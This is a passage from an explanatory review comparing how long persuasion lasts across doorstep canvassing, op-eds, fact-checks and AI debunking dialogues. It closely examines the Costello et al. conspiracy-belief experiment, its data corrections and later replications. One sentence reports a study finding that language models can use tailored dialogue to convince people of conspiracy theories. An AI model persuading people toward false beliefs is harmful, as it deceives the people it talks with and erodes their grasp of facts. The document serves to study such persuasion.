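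The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, 0.08 standard deviations is about 4 percentage points. The first surveys began four days after the immigration conversations and a week after the others.

| Conversation | Outcome | First survey | One month | About 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, doorstep | policy | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
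| | prejudice | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Transgender people, doorstep, personal stories and video | policy | 0.09 | 0.07 | not measured |
| | prejudice | 0.09 | 0.09 | not measured |
| Transgender people, doorstep, video story only | policy | 0.07 | 0.05 | not measured |
| | prejudice | 0.10 | 0.07 | not measured |
| Transgender people, telephone | policy | 0.03 | 0.03 | not measured |
| | prejudice | 0.05 | 0.06 | not measured |

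The effects were small, and the doorstep conversations about transgender people had about half the effect of those in Miami. Kalla and Broockman had predicted a weaker result because the organizations had less practice with long conversations.

The immigration experiment gives the best evidence of persistence. About 73% of the first measured effect on policy views remained after about four and a half months, though given the uncertainty in the final measurement alone, the share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to all of it. By then, the effect on prejudice was no longer clearly different from zero. The conversations took place shortly before the 2018 midterm elections, while President Trump was repeatedly warning of a caravan of migrants, so the effect on policy views lasted despite strong opposing messages.

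The baseline for these retention shares is a survey taken several days after the conversation. If an effect had a two-day half-life, three-quarters of it would be gone by the fourth day, before the first survey. Experiments that survey people immediately after a conversation would capture that loss. Deep canvassing can therefore look more durable than an AI dialogue only because its effect was first measured later.

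In the immigration experiment, a third group had a shorter conversation with the same arguments and corrections but no exchange of stories. The shorter version had no detectable effect, and the full version did significantly better. But the full version averaged 11 minutes and the shorter one 5, so length could explain part of the difference. Kalla and Broockman reply that filling the extra time with anything else would have introduced another difference, and that the longer doorstep conversation about transgender people worked no better than the shorter one.

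This comparison shows that exchanging stories helped change attitudes, but we can't tell from it whether stories make a change last, because the conversation without them had no clear effect to begin with. To test durability, researchers would need to compare two kinds of conversation that work about equally well at first, then survey people over several months.

The doorstep conversation about transgender people could work even when voters didn't tell a story of their own. In one version, canvassers showed and discussed a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilet, without asking about the voter's experiences or sharing their own. This version had similar effects to the one that added personal stories, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference.

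In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) separately tested kinds of storytelling that earlier experiments had combined. Their field and survey experiments support perspective-getting, their term for hearing about the experiences of someone from the group concerned. This agrees with the result for the video and is some evidence that deep canvassing depends less on voters reflecting on their own past than the Miami experiment had suggested. The same two researchers conducted all these trials, so replications by other teams would be especially valuable.

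Lasting persuasion is therefore not unique to AI. Ten-minute doorstep conversations with a stranger changed some attitudes for three months in Miami and for more than four months in the immigration experiment. But the effects of a conversation don't always last. Working America's early gains in Ohio seem to have faded by election day, and the human persuaders in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues had almost no measurable effect left after several months. Whether a person or a machine does the talking can't by itself explain these differences, because the conversations also differed in subject, method and what people heard afterwards.

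## How long do written arguments and fact-checks last?

Television ads and AI dialogues differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to show why one's effect might outlast the other's.

Comparing AI dialogues with static messages, such as op-eds and fact-checks, can help explain why belief change might last. Both rely on text and evidence, and researchers often test them on similar online participants, but static messages don't respond to the reader. If the effects of static messages fade as quickly as those of ads, the back-and-forth becomes a more plausible reason for lasting change. Reading good evidence with some care may be enough if static messages keep much of their effect.

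### Op-eds after ten and thirty days

*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) tested five opinion articles from *Newsweek*, *USA Today*, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. All five argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat income tax or vouchers for veterans to buy private health insurance. Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a think tank whose scholars wrote four of the articles. Cato also paid the participants, though it agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found.

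In the larger experiment, 3,571 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, read one randomly chosen op-ed or none. Reading took two to four minutes. Everyone then answered questions about all five topics. The second experiment tested four of the op-eds on 2,181 people who worked in politics, policy, the media or finance. These sample sizes come from *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, a list of small corrections that don't change the conclusions.

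The op-eds moved attitudes by an average of 0.52 standard deviations in the online sample and 0.28 among the professionals. In the online sample, about 70% of readers leaned towards the author's side, compared with 50% of people who hadn't read the op-ed. Each op-ed had little effect on opinions about the other topics, so readers seem to have responded to its particular argument.

The researchers surveyed both samples again after ten days and the online sample once more after thirty. Among people who answered every survey, about half of the immediate effect remained each time. In the online sample, 69% of people returned for the last survey, and which op-ed they had read had no detectable effect on whether they returned.

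Coppock, Ekins and Kirby had expected the effect to keep shrinking after day ten, but it hardly changed. With a half-life of ten days, it would have fallen to an eighth of its original size by day thirty. They suggest that part of the immediate effect fades because it comes from considerations the op-ed has just brought to mind, while the rest lasts because it comes from information the op-ed gave readers.

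That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Demand effects confined to the first survey could produce the same pattern. We also can't tell whether the lost half disappeared gradually or within an hour, because nobody answered questions in between.

### Fact-checks during the 2020 election

Fact-checks, like the conspiracy dialogues, try to change belief in a specific claim, so they are a closer comparison than op-eds. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023) ran the eight election experiments cited earlier as an example of an uncertain retention share. They used PolitiFact's fact-checks of 21 false claims that were circulating at the time. For each claim, they randomly assigned people to read the claim alone, the claim followed by the fact-check, or neither.

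Reading a false claim raised belief in it by an average of 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and also reading the fact-check lowered belief by 10.5 points. People who read both ended up about 6 points below those who read neither. At the end of the first survey, the researchers showed the fact-check to everyone who had read only the false claim, because leaving them misinformed would have been unethical. The follow-ups therefore compare people who had read both with people who had read neither.

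This makes the retention share harder to interpret. Suppose half of the fact-check's effect disappears in a week while the false claim's effect stays the same. The gap between the groups would shrink from about 6 points to 1, so the retention share would be about 15%, even though half of the fact-check's effect had lasted. If the false claim's effect faded first, the retention share would be too high.

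The share remaining after one week was also corrected, from 66% to 49%. According to *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, the article's figures for both follow-ups were left over from an earlier version of the analysis. The article's appendix gave 49% and 43%. The 43% was also wrong, because someone had copied a block of code without fully updating it, so the calculation used answers from the second survey instead of the third.

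The corrected record therefore supports an effect after one week but not after more than two weeks. The 34% share at the later measurement corresponds to an average effect of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 11.6.

The one fact-check that kept nearly all of its effect concerned a claim that Donald Trump had said "Good" about children being separated from their parents. Of the other five, one had no clear effect even at the start, and four may still have had some effect later, so the *Errata* goes too far in concluding that the effects of all five did not last.

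Two other sets of experiments found that a similar share of the effect remained after two weeks. Coppock, Gross and colleagues report that when Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in three countries, 40% of the average effect remained, and they could still detect an effect for 11 of 17 claims. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* reports a share of 39% in experiments run in the summer of 2021 in countries including Brazil, Nigeria, Indonesia and France. Porter and Wood worked on all three projects, so these results aren't fully independent.

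### COVID-19 fact-checks after a month or more

Coppock, Gross and colleagues also acknowledge a conflicting result from another team, which tested COVID-19 fact-checks in the United States, Great Britain and Canada and found that their effects did not last. Participants read either four fact-checks or four unrelated articles. The fact-checks rebutted claims that hydroxychloroquine or antibiotics could cure the disease, as well as the conspiracy theories that China had created the virus as a bioweapon and that a group funded by Bill Gates had patented it. The evidence about duration comes only from the United States and Great Britain, because the Canadian experiments had no follow-up.

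Participants rated the accuracy of the false claims on a scale from 1 to 4. The fact-checks immediately lowered the average rating by 0.23 points in the United States and 0.25 in Britain. By the next survey, roughly five weeks later in the United States and eight in Britain, the researchers could no longer detect an effect. The samples were large enough for the intervals to rule out a remaining effect of more than about a quarter of the original in the United States, or about a third in Britain.

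Some participants read the same fact-checks again in that later survey. The second reading didn't detectably strengthen the effect, and a final American survey seven months later showed no consistent sign that either reading had made a lasting difference.

These results may conflict less with the two-week findings than they seem to. An effect that falls to 40% of its original size in two weeks has a half-life of about 11 days. If it kept fading at that rate, about 10% would be left after five weeks and 3% after eight, and these surveys probably couldn't have detected effects that small. The researchers also suggested that the volume of pandemic news might have overwhelmed the fact-checks.

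Few other studies could show how long a reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasts. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz. The meta-analysis covered 56 samples in which researchers had tried to reduce such beliefs, and the vast majority of the studies measured only the immediate change.

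The word "persistence" can also cause confusion in this research because it doesn't always refer to duration. In a meta-analysis of corrections to false claims about science, Chan and Albarracin (2025, *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*) use "misinformation persistence" to mean the influence a false claim still has after people have read the correction, not how long the correction works.

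### Do people need to remember the correction?

After a correction, belief in a false claim often drifts back towards its earlier level, which psychologists call belief regression. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens because people forget the correction. Participants rated 16 false and 16 true statements from 0 to 10. The researchers then told two-thirds of the participants which statements were true and which were false, with a short explanation and a reputable source for each. One false statement was that mercury in vaccines can cause harm. The correction explained that the body quickly gets rid of the type of mercury in vaccines.

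Everyone rated the statements again straight away and a month later, when 612 of the original 699 people took part. Those who had seen the corrections also said whether they remembered the researchers presenting each statement as true or false. The researchers measured belief regression as

b = (d − i) / (p − i)

where p is belief before the correction, i is belief immediately after it and d is belief a month later. If belief falls from 6 to 2 and then climbs back to 4, b is 0.5, meaning that half of the change has been lost. For one person, 1 − b is the part of the change that remains. It resembles a retention share but doesn't subtract changes in the control group.

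People can still believe a false claim after it is corrected because they have forgotten the correction or because they remember it and disagree. Over a month, forgetting became four times as common, while disagreement stayed about the same. Of the people who believed a false claim after a month, 57% thought the researchers had told them it was true. Differences in memory accounted for 66% of the variation in how far people's beliefs drifted back, after adjustment for measurement error.

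One explanation is that people mistake familiarity for truth. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, describe how repeating a statement can make it seem more believable, unless people recall that it was false. If that memory fades while the claim still feels familiar, belief can return. It may still be reasonable to repeat a false claim in order to correct it. Wahlheim and colleagues point out that beliefs in the study by Swire-Thompson and colleagues never rose above their original level, although every correction restated the claim. Earlier headline experiments also found that people remembered corrections better when the corrections included the false version alongside the true one.

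A strong association between memory and belief doesn't prove that forgetting causes belief to return, because people who have come to believe a statement again may guess that the researchers presented it as true. In a better test, reported in *Combatting rumors around the French election*, some participants answered questions about a fact-checking article just after reading it, which helped them remember it a week later. But they believed the rumour no less than the other participants did, and their belief had risen by a similar small amount. The participants were Americans who mostly knew little about the election, so few would have had strong earlier beliefs to return to.

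Reminders had more success in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), which covers two experiments with 6,983 people. The effects of fact-checks mostly faded within two weeks, but they lasted longer when people received what the researchers called accuracy reminders. In one experiment, the researchers also randomly assigned how long people waited before the follow-up. Reminders may refresh people's memory or simply persuade them a second time, so the evidence that reminders prolong a correction's effect is stronger than the evidence that better memory alone would do so.

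### How static text compares with television

The table lists the studies with an available retention share. The retention shares for the two COVID-19 follow-ups are upper limits, calculated by dividing the largest remaining effect compatible with the data by the immediate effect.

| Message | Outcome | Follow-up | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Op-eds, online sample | policy attitudes | 10 days | about 50% |
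| Op-eds, online sample | policy attitudes | 30 days | about 50% |
| Op-eds, professionals | policy attitudes | 10 days | about 50% |
| Election fact-checks | belief in a claim | 1 week | 49% |
| Election fact-checks, six claims | belief in a claim | over 2 weeks | 34% (−7% to 76%) |
| Fact-checks in three countries | belief in a claim | 2 weeks | 40% |
| Vaccine corrections in ten countries | belief in a claim | 2 weeks | 39% |
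| COVID-19 fact-checks, United States | belief in a claim | about 5 weeks | at most about 24% |
| COVID-19 fact-checks, Great Britain | belief in a claim | about 8 weeks | at most about 35% |

The effects of static text seem to last longer than those of television ads. About half of the effect of the election fact-checks remained after a week, when the Texas ads had almost no effect left. For presidential ads, the power curve that Hill and colleagues favoured puts the remaining effect at 28% after one week and 19% after two. Their exponential curve puts it at 41% after two weeks, about the same as for fact-checks, which makes the difference between text and ads less certain.

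The experiments may also have tested text under easier conditions than campaign ads face. Participants read the whole message because it was part of a survey, and after an op-ed about railway funding they probably heard few arguments from the other side. Campaign ads compete for attention, and opponents try to undo their effect. The COVID-19 fact-checks faced more competition than most static messages, and they also have the least evidence of a lasting effect.

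The op-eds lasted best, keeping about half of their effect after a month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reported that AI conversations kept 36% to 42%. The samples and topics differed, but a message evidently doesn't have to be interactive to have an effect that lasts for weeks. Fact-checks typically lost half or more of their effect within two weeks. Costello and colleagues reported that the effect of their AI dialogues was undiminished after two months, which none of these static messages matched.

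## What did the conspiracy-belief experiment find, and what did its correction change?

Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as the need for certainty or control. If that is right, evidence should do little to change these beliefs, since believers at some level want to believe. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier debunking had failed because it didn't address each person's reasons for believing. Two people who think the US government was behind the September 11 attacks may rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal can miss what convinced either one. A language model can respond to the reasons each person gives.

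### What participants did

Costello and colleagues ran Study 1 in January 2024 and Study 2 in February and March. They recruited Americans from an online pool of paid survey participants, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity.

People in Study 1 first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. They then described a theory they found credible and the evidence or events that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, summarized the theory in one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the sentence was true. The researchers excluded from the analysis anyone who named no conspiracy theory, rated theirs below 50 or thought the AI's summary was inaccurate. For everyone else, that theory was the focal belief, and the rating was the baseline for measuring change.

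The researchers told all participants they would be talking to an AI. They randomly assigned 60% of them to an AI dialogue about the focal belief. The model received the person's theory, reasons and rating, along with an instruction to use simple language to argue the person out of the belief. It couldn't search the web. The person's written reasons served as the opening message, so the AI's first reply addressed them. After three rounds, the participant rated the same sentence again.

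The other 40%, the control group, had a similar three-round conversation with the AI about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs.

*Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, the Slovenian version of an article Costello, Pennycook and Rand wrote for *MIT Technology Review*, gives an example of how the AI argued. People who doubt the official account of September 11 often point out that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot accepted this but disputed the conclusion. It cited the American Institute of Steel Construction, which says jet fuel burns hot enough to reduce steel's strength by more than half. That would be enough to bring down the towers.

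Some participants were enthusiastic. One person who had discussed the Illuminati, a supposed secret society that controls world events, called the conversation "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense".

The AI did most of the writing. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined conversations from a public website where the researchers let anyone try the dialogue. Most of the AI's messages were over 400 words long, while most of the visitors' messages were under 50. Costello and colleagues report that the AI's replies in the experiment were also often hundreds of words long, with lists and headings. Participants must have spent much of the eight-minute conversation reading, which makes the treatment more like an op-ed or a fact-check than the word "dialogue" suggests.

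### The effect on the day

The AI dialogue lowered belief in both studies. The table gives the original figures, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect, in points | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
| Fall in the treated group, as a share of starting belief | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in the control group, as a share of starting belief | 1.0% | 2.9% |

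The widely reported 20% is how much belief fell in the treated group alone. Subtracting the control group's fall leaves about 20% in Study 1 and 16% in Study 2.

In Study 2 the researchers checked whether rating 15 theories at the start had suggested ideas to participants. They dropped those ratings and asked about conspiracy theories less directly. They also disabled pasting to make it harder for participants to answer with chatbot text. The effect was about a quarter smaller than in Study 1, though the two intervals overlap slightly. In a supplementary sample from Lucid, a survey supplier whose participants tend to be less attentive, the effect was 11.0 points (5.9 to 16.1).

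An AI had written the sentence that participants rated, so the effect might have depended on the AI's wording. To check, Costello and colleagues looked at 303 people in Study 1 whose focal belief closely matched one of the 15 theories they had rated at the start. On those standard questions, the effect was 12.0 points (7.5 to 16.6).

MIT Sloan's press release *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) described about one in four participants as having disavowed their theory. The corresponding figure in Study 1 is the 27.4% of the treated group whose belief rating ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Someone who moved from 55 to 45 would count, so "disavowed" is too strong for at least some of them.

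The effect was smaller among people who considered their theory more important to their view of the world. Among those who called it extremely important, the effect was 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. The effect was larger among people who trusted AI and institutions more. The dialogue also reduced belief in politically charged theories, by 10.6 points for those about fraud in the 2020 election and 11.8 points for those about COVID-19.

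The AI could have lowered belief by inventing evidence, so the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 of its claims, taken from example conversations on the main topics. The fact-checker rated 127 as true and one as misleading. These claims were a small selection from thousands of conversations, but there was no evidence in them that the effect depended on false claims.

### Who came back after two months

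Costello and colleagues recontacted only the participants in Study 1. After ten days 631 answered, and after two months 529 did. Based on the published dropout rates, about 315 of these 529 were in the treated group and 214 in the control group. The dataset Costello and colleagues deposited in September 2026 also has follow-up answers for Study 1 only.

The evidence that the effect lasts two months therefore comes from 529 people in one study, about a quarter of the 2,190 believers reported in the original abstract. Study 2, where the immediate effect was smaller, provides no evidence about how long the effect lasts.

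The researchers used a mixed-effects model to test whether the effect had faded. This form of regression accounts for some people giving consistently higher ratings than others. The model produced the 0.03-point change at two months, with an interval reaching about 2.3 points in either direction. At ten days, they reported a change of 0.63 points, with an interval from −2.72 to 1.46. The midpoint of that interval is −0.63, so the published estimate is probably missing its minus sign.

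If the change at two months measures how much of the effect disappeared, a loss of 2.3 points would be about 14% of the immediate effect, so at least 86% would remain. If the effect decayed at a constant rate, its half-life would be at least about nine months. That would justify MIT Sloan's description of the effect as "undiminished".

However, the 0.03 may not measure a change in the gap between the treated and control groups. Costello and colleagues describe a model with terms for group and for time, but they don't mention a term that would let the groups change differently. Without one, the estimate would be the average change across everyone in both groups. If belief rose by 4 points in the treated group and fell by 6 in the control group, that average could still be zero, even though the gap had shrunk by 10 points. That pattern is unlikely, but the average change couldn't rule it out.

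By two months, 32.1% of the treated group and 31.1% of the control group had dropped out. Treated people who dropped out had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed. It would be more informative to know whether the conversation had initially changed the dropouts' beliefs as much as those of the people who stayed.

The researchers still estimated an effect of 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9), about three-quarters of its immediate size, when they assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief. But their calculation used a missing share of 14%, which is close to the dropout rate after ten days and less than half the rate after two months.

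A rough version of the same assumption for the two-month survey is that the 68% who returned kept the full effect and the other 32% lost all of it. The average effect would then be about 11.5 points, or 68% of the full effect, which implies a half-life of about three and a half months. Even then, the effect would have faded far more slowly than the effects of television ads, and more slowly at first than those of the op-eds.

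### Spillover to other conspiracy theories

Participants in Study 1 rated the 15 well-known theories before and after the conversation, so the researchers could test whether arguing against one theory weakened belief in others. They left out any theory that matched the participant's focal belief. Average belief in the rest fell by 3.05 points in the treated group (2.20 to 3.90) and rose by 1.64 points in the control group.

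Two months later, the treated group's average belief was still 2.46 points below its starting level (1.49 to 3.44). Because this comparison leaves out the control group, it doesn't measure the treatment's effect at two months.

Most participants didn't believe most of the 15 theories, which left little room for change. The researchers therefore ran a separate analysis of only the theories that each participant had rated above 50 at the start. Belief in these fell by 9.39 points in the treated group and 3.32 in the control group, a gap of about 6.1 points. At two months the gap was 5.34 points (2.29 to 8.40).

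That gives a retention share of 88%, but the uncertainty in the follow-up alone allows for anything from about 38% retained to no loss at all. The data therefore support a lasting spillover effect but don't show that it kept its full strength. The dialogue may have made people more sceptical of conspiracy theories in general, but a demand effect could also have lowered the ratings.

Study 2 replaced these ratings with questions about behaviour. Treated participants were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. They were not clearly less willing to join a protest supporting it. The researchers asked about these intentions only on the day of the dialogue and didn't observe what people later did.

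### The expression of concern and the corrected data

*Science* published the article on 13 September 2024. In February 2026 the journal's publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, chose the article for its top honours, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot uses AI to make belief in conspiracy theories crumble* (2026).

The researchers then learned of problems that made some published values hard to reproduce from the public dataset. They investigated and informed *Science* in May 2026. In June the journal issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while an evaluation continues.

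Phelan describes two faults. The screening rules in the article didn't match those in the code that produced the results, so the analysis didn't include exactly the people it was supposed to. A mistake in merging files had also added extra rows to the public dataset. Such rows can shift an average and make an estimate look more precise than it is.

Costello told Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that none of the findings or conclusions would change, but declined to give details while *Science* was evaluating the new analysis. Phelan reported that, according to the researchers, the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, though the journal had not yet finished checking their reanalysis.

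The accepted manuscript of the original article contains some inconsistencies. In the main text, 20.6% of the 1,055 people in Study 1, or about 217, named no genuine conspiracy theory, but the methods section gives the number as 157. The samples for the two studies, 774 and 1,553, add up to 2,327, but the abstract gives 2,190. Much of that difference would disappear if the 1,553 still included the 9.4% of people in Study 2 who said the AI had summarized their theory inaccurately.

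The follow-up numbers also conflict. The published dropout rate after ten days matches a Study 1 sample of 748 people, but the rate after two months matches a sample of 774. *Science* didn't identify which values were hard to reproduce, so these conflicts may not be what prompted its notice.

On 29 September 2026, Costello and colleagues deposited corrected data in Dryad, a public repository. The corrected sample for Study 1 has 748 participants. The table compares the original record with the new data and revised abstract.

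| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sample in Study 1 | 774 | 748 |
| Sample in Study 2 | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Believers in the abstract | 2,190 | 2,044, all with ratings before and after |
| Immediate effect | about 20% (16.8 and 12.3 points) | about 20% |
| Two months later | effect remained; belief changed by 0.03 points (−2.24 to 2.31) | effect remained |

The two corrected samples add up to 2,094, so 50 of those people lack at least one of the two ratings.

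The change in sample size is too small to matter much for the immediate effect. Study 1 has 26 fewer people than before. Even if all 26 had been in the treated group and their belief had fallen by 80 points each, removing them would reduce the group's average fall only from about 17 points to about 13. This assumes that the correction only removed people. Inconsistent screening could also have excluded some who belonged in the analysis, in which case the correction would have added them and removed more than 26 others.

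The correction provides less reassurance about the two-month result. The revised abstract uses the word "remained" but gives no estimate in points, so the effect could be as large as before or considerably smaller. Costello and colleagues put the full analysis, a list of corrections and a summary table in a separate package on Zenodo, another public repository. The claim that almost nothing was lost is best treated as provisional until other researchers have checked the corrected two-month estimate.

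Costello and colleagues also kept their original rules for whose answers counted in the follow-up analysis, so the correction doesn't test whether other reasonable rules would give the same result at two months.

The corrected analysis also uses model-based standard errors, which assume that answers vary equally around the prediction for everyone. The accepted manuscript describes robust standard errors, which don't need that assumption. The choice can change the width of an uncertainty interval but not the estimate. The corrected analysis of protest intentions uses only the second of the two survey waves in Study 2, because participants in the first couldn't tell whether the question meant a protest for or against their theory.

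As of early October 2026, *Science* doesn't appear to have published its own correction notice. The Zenodo package contains corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials for the article, which suggests a formal correction was in preparation.

### Reproducing an analysis and replicating a finding

To reproduce a result, researchers run the same analysis on the same data and see whether they get the same numbers. To replicate it, they collect new data and see whether the finding appears again. A result can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if a faulty sample produced a misleading estimate, anyone with the same data and code would reproduce that estimate.

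Both kinds of failure are common. SCORE, a large project to check published social science, found that about 9% of the results it reanalysed were completely different from the originals and another 14% were only roughly the same, according to The New York Times (2026). Abel Brodeur, an economist who runs a similar project, told the newspaper that mistakes in formatting data or writing code can cause such failures. Science Friday's *Why so many studies can’t be replicated* (2026) reported that only about half of the findings held up in replication.

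The faults in the conspiracy experiment were problems with reproducing its reported results. Other researchers can use the corrected files and code to check whether the reported numbers follow from the answers participants gave in 2024. This can matter for claims about how long effects last, as it did when Coppock and colleagues corrected their work on fact-checks.

But no correction can recover the answers of people who never returned, or show whether those who did return had really changed their minds or whether the effect would last two months in another sample. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that journals should rerun the analysis from the researchers' data and code before they accept a paper. That might have caught the screening and merging errors, but it wouldn't have tested the finding on new people, as Nyhan and his students have done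 in two experiments.

Dollman describes the analysis of the public website as a replication of the original result. Of the visitors in the analysis, 61% became less certain of their theory, 17% more certain, and the rest didn't change. The site had drawn more than 30,000 visitors, but most didn't finish, and those who did were unusually educated and mostly Democrats. The site had no control group, so some of the fall in certainty may have happened without the AI's arguments. Dollman reports ratings only from before and after the conversation, so they don't show whether the change lasted.

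## Have later debunking experiments found lasting effects too?

Later experiments have repeatedly found that an AI dialogue lowers belief in a conspiracy theory on the same day. There is less evidence on whether the drop lasts, but it suggests that part of it does. In an experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories, about half of the change seems to have remained after five weeks. In a study of Republicans' trust in elections, where an AI tutor supplemented written lessons, about a third of the change remained after two weeks.

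### Tests of the immediate effect

Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the 2024 results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth. Nyhan had no part in the original study, so this is the most direct outside support for it. But his published remarks don't include the number of participants, the size of the effects or whether anyone answered a second survey weeks later. The experiments therefore support the immediate effect, but we can't tell from his remarks whether it lasts.

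*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) also shares no author with the original 2024 paper. Its chatbot imitated street epistemology, a way of talking to people about how they reached a belief and how reliable their reasons are. The chatbot asked for reasons in favour of a conspiracy theory, then for any doubts, and supplied no evidence. Other participants wrote down their reasons or their doubts without an AI.

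Belief fell in all three groups, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Belief did not change significantly among the people most inclined to see conspiracies behind events.

These results are hard to interpret because every participant did some kind of reflection task. For each person, the researchers had also chosen a theory that the person rated close to 8 out of 10, so ratings were likely to fall a little anyway. Another group described their doubts about harmless statements, such as a claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief fell by a similar amount. Reflection may weaken any belief, or people may just give lower ratings the second time. The second rating also came immediately after the task, so it doesn't show whether any change lasted.

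The public DebunkBot website offers far more conversations but weaker evidence. It had no control group, and many of the visitors Dollman analysed weren't suitable subjects for a debunking test. The AI that screened their answers judged that 44% of those who wrote at least 30 characters had not described a conspiracy theory, and two-thirds of this group continued anyway. About 6% of visitors rated their theory at 0 both before and after the conversation, so they had no belief to lose. Another 3% answered 50 both times, which may mean they never moved the slider from its starting position.

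About a third of visitors also refused to let researchers use their data, and Dollman points out that researchers would most like to study people this wary. Some visitors claimed to believe that birds aren't real, and the site's invitation to "Test your beliefs against an AI" may have encouraged others to treat the conversation as a contest.

Members of the 2024 team have also tried the method on belief in election fraud. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues studied conservative Americans, most of whom had voted for Donald Trump in 2020. In the second of two studies, some participants discussed their reasons for doubting the 2020 result with the AI, while a control group debated whether cats or dogs make better companions. The election dialogue took 2.8 points (standard error 1.27) off belief that fraud had changed the outcome, and 3.1 points (standard error 1.01)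 off people's confidence in their own account of the election. In the researchers' primary analysis, the drop in confidence was 4.4 points.

The comparison group in their other study also talked to an AI that rejected the fraud claim, but that AI gave no evidence. The differences of about 2 points between the groups therefore show only what the tailored arguments added, not the full effect of a dialogue. Both studies measured belief right after the conversation. Their results suggest that the immediate effect depends heavily on the topic, since 3 or 4 points is about a quarter of what the 2024 experiment found.

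Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that a model can use the same kind of conversation to talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

*Human-AI dialogue research*, by Rand, Pennycook and Costello of the 2024 team, lists working papers on climate change scepticism and on parents' concerns about the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that can cause cancer. The list gives titles and links but no results, so it shows only that the team has studied these topics. Testing whether dialogues change vaccination decisions would take a follow-up of weeks or months, because a parent who agrees to a vaccine on the day of the dialogue still has to arrange it.

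### Antisemitic conspiracy theories after five weeks

For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, including Costello, Pennycook and Rand, asked people about the same belief again after more than a month. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, published the report.

In January 2025 the researchers surveyed 2,432 American adults and kept the 1,224 who rated at least one of six antisemitic theories above 50 out of 100. One of the theories was that Jewish families such as the Rothschilds manipulate world events. As in the 2024 experiment, participants described their theory and their evidence for it, then rated an AI's one-sentence summary. The theory was the one they had rated highest. They then had one of three experiences:

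- a dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, which argued against the theory
- an unrelated chat with the same model about working from home
- the unrelated chat, followed by a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous

The dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated chat (95% interval 10.5 to 15.7), close to the original results. Compared with the bare warning, it lowered belief by 9.3 points (6.4 to 12.1). The warning made the study's purpose obvious, so if the result were only a demand effect, the warning should have worked nearly as well as the dialogue. It lowered belief by only about 4 points. This strongly confirms the immediate effect, with a different company's model and on beliefs tied to prejudice.

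Between 35 and 44 days later, 896 people (73%) returned and rated the same sentence again. The return rate did not differ detectably between the groups. Rabb and colleagues report that 49% of the original effect remained, but they did not get this figure by dividing one gap between groups by another. They fitted an equation to everyone's individual changes:

change after five weeks = a + b × (change on the day) + c × (belief before)

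The value of b is 1 if people keep all of the change they showed on the day and 0 if they lose all of it. The estimate was 0.49, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.53. The researchers prefer this method because it is more precise. The equation takes into account that someone whose belief didn't change during the conversation can't be expected to show a lasting change.

But b can also reflect changes unrelated to persuasion. Suppose two people in the control group both start with a rating of 90. One means it, but the other meant 70 and moved the slider carelessly. They answer 90 and 70 a few minutes later, and again five weeks later. For these two people b is 1, even though nobody persuaded either of them. Careless answers in the second rating would instead make b too low. The narrow interval therefore doesn't mean we know the retention share to within a few points.

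Average belief in the treated group fell from 82.3 to 67.4 after the dialogue and had risen only to 70.3 at the follow-up, so 80% of the drop remained. Rabb and colleagues say the effect shrank mostly because belief in the control group fell over the same weeks. They had admitted only people with high belief ratings and had them discuss the theory they rated highest, so some decline was likely in every group, including the treated one. The 80% figure therefore overstates the dialogue's lasting effect.

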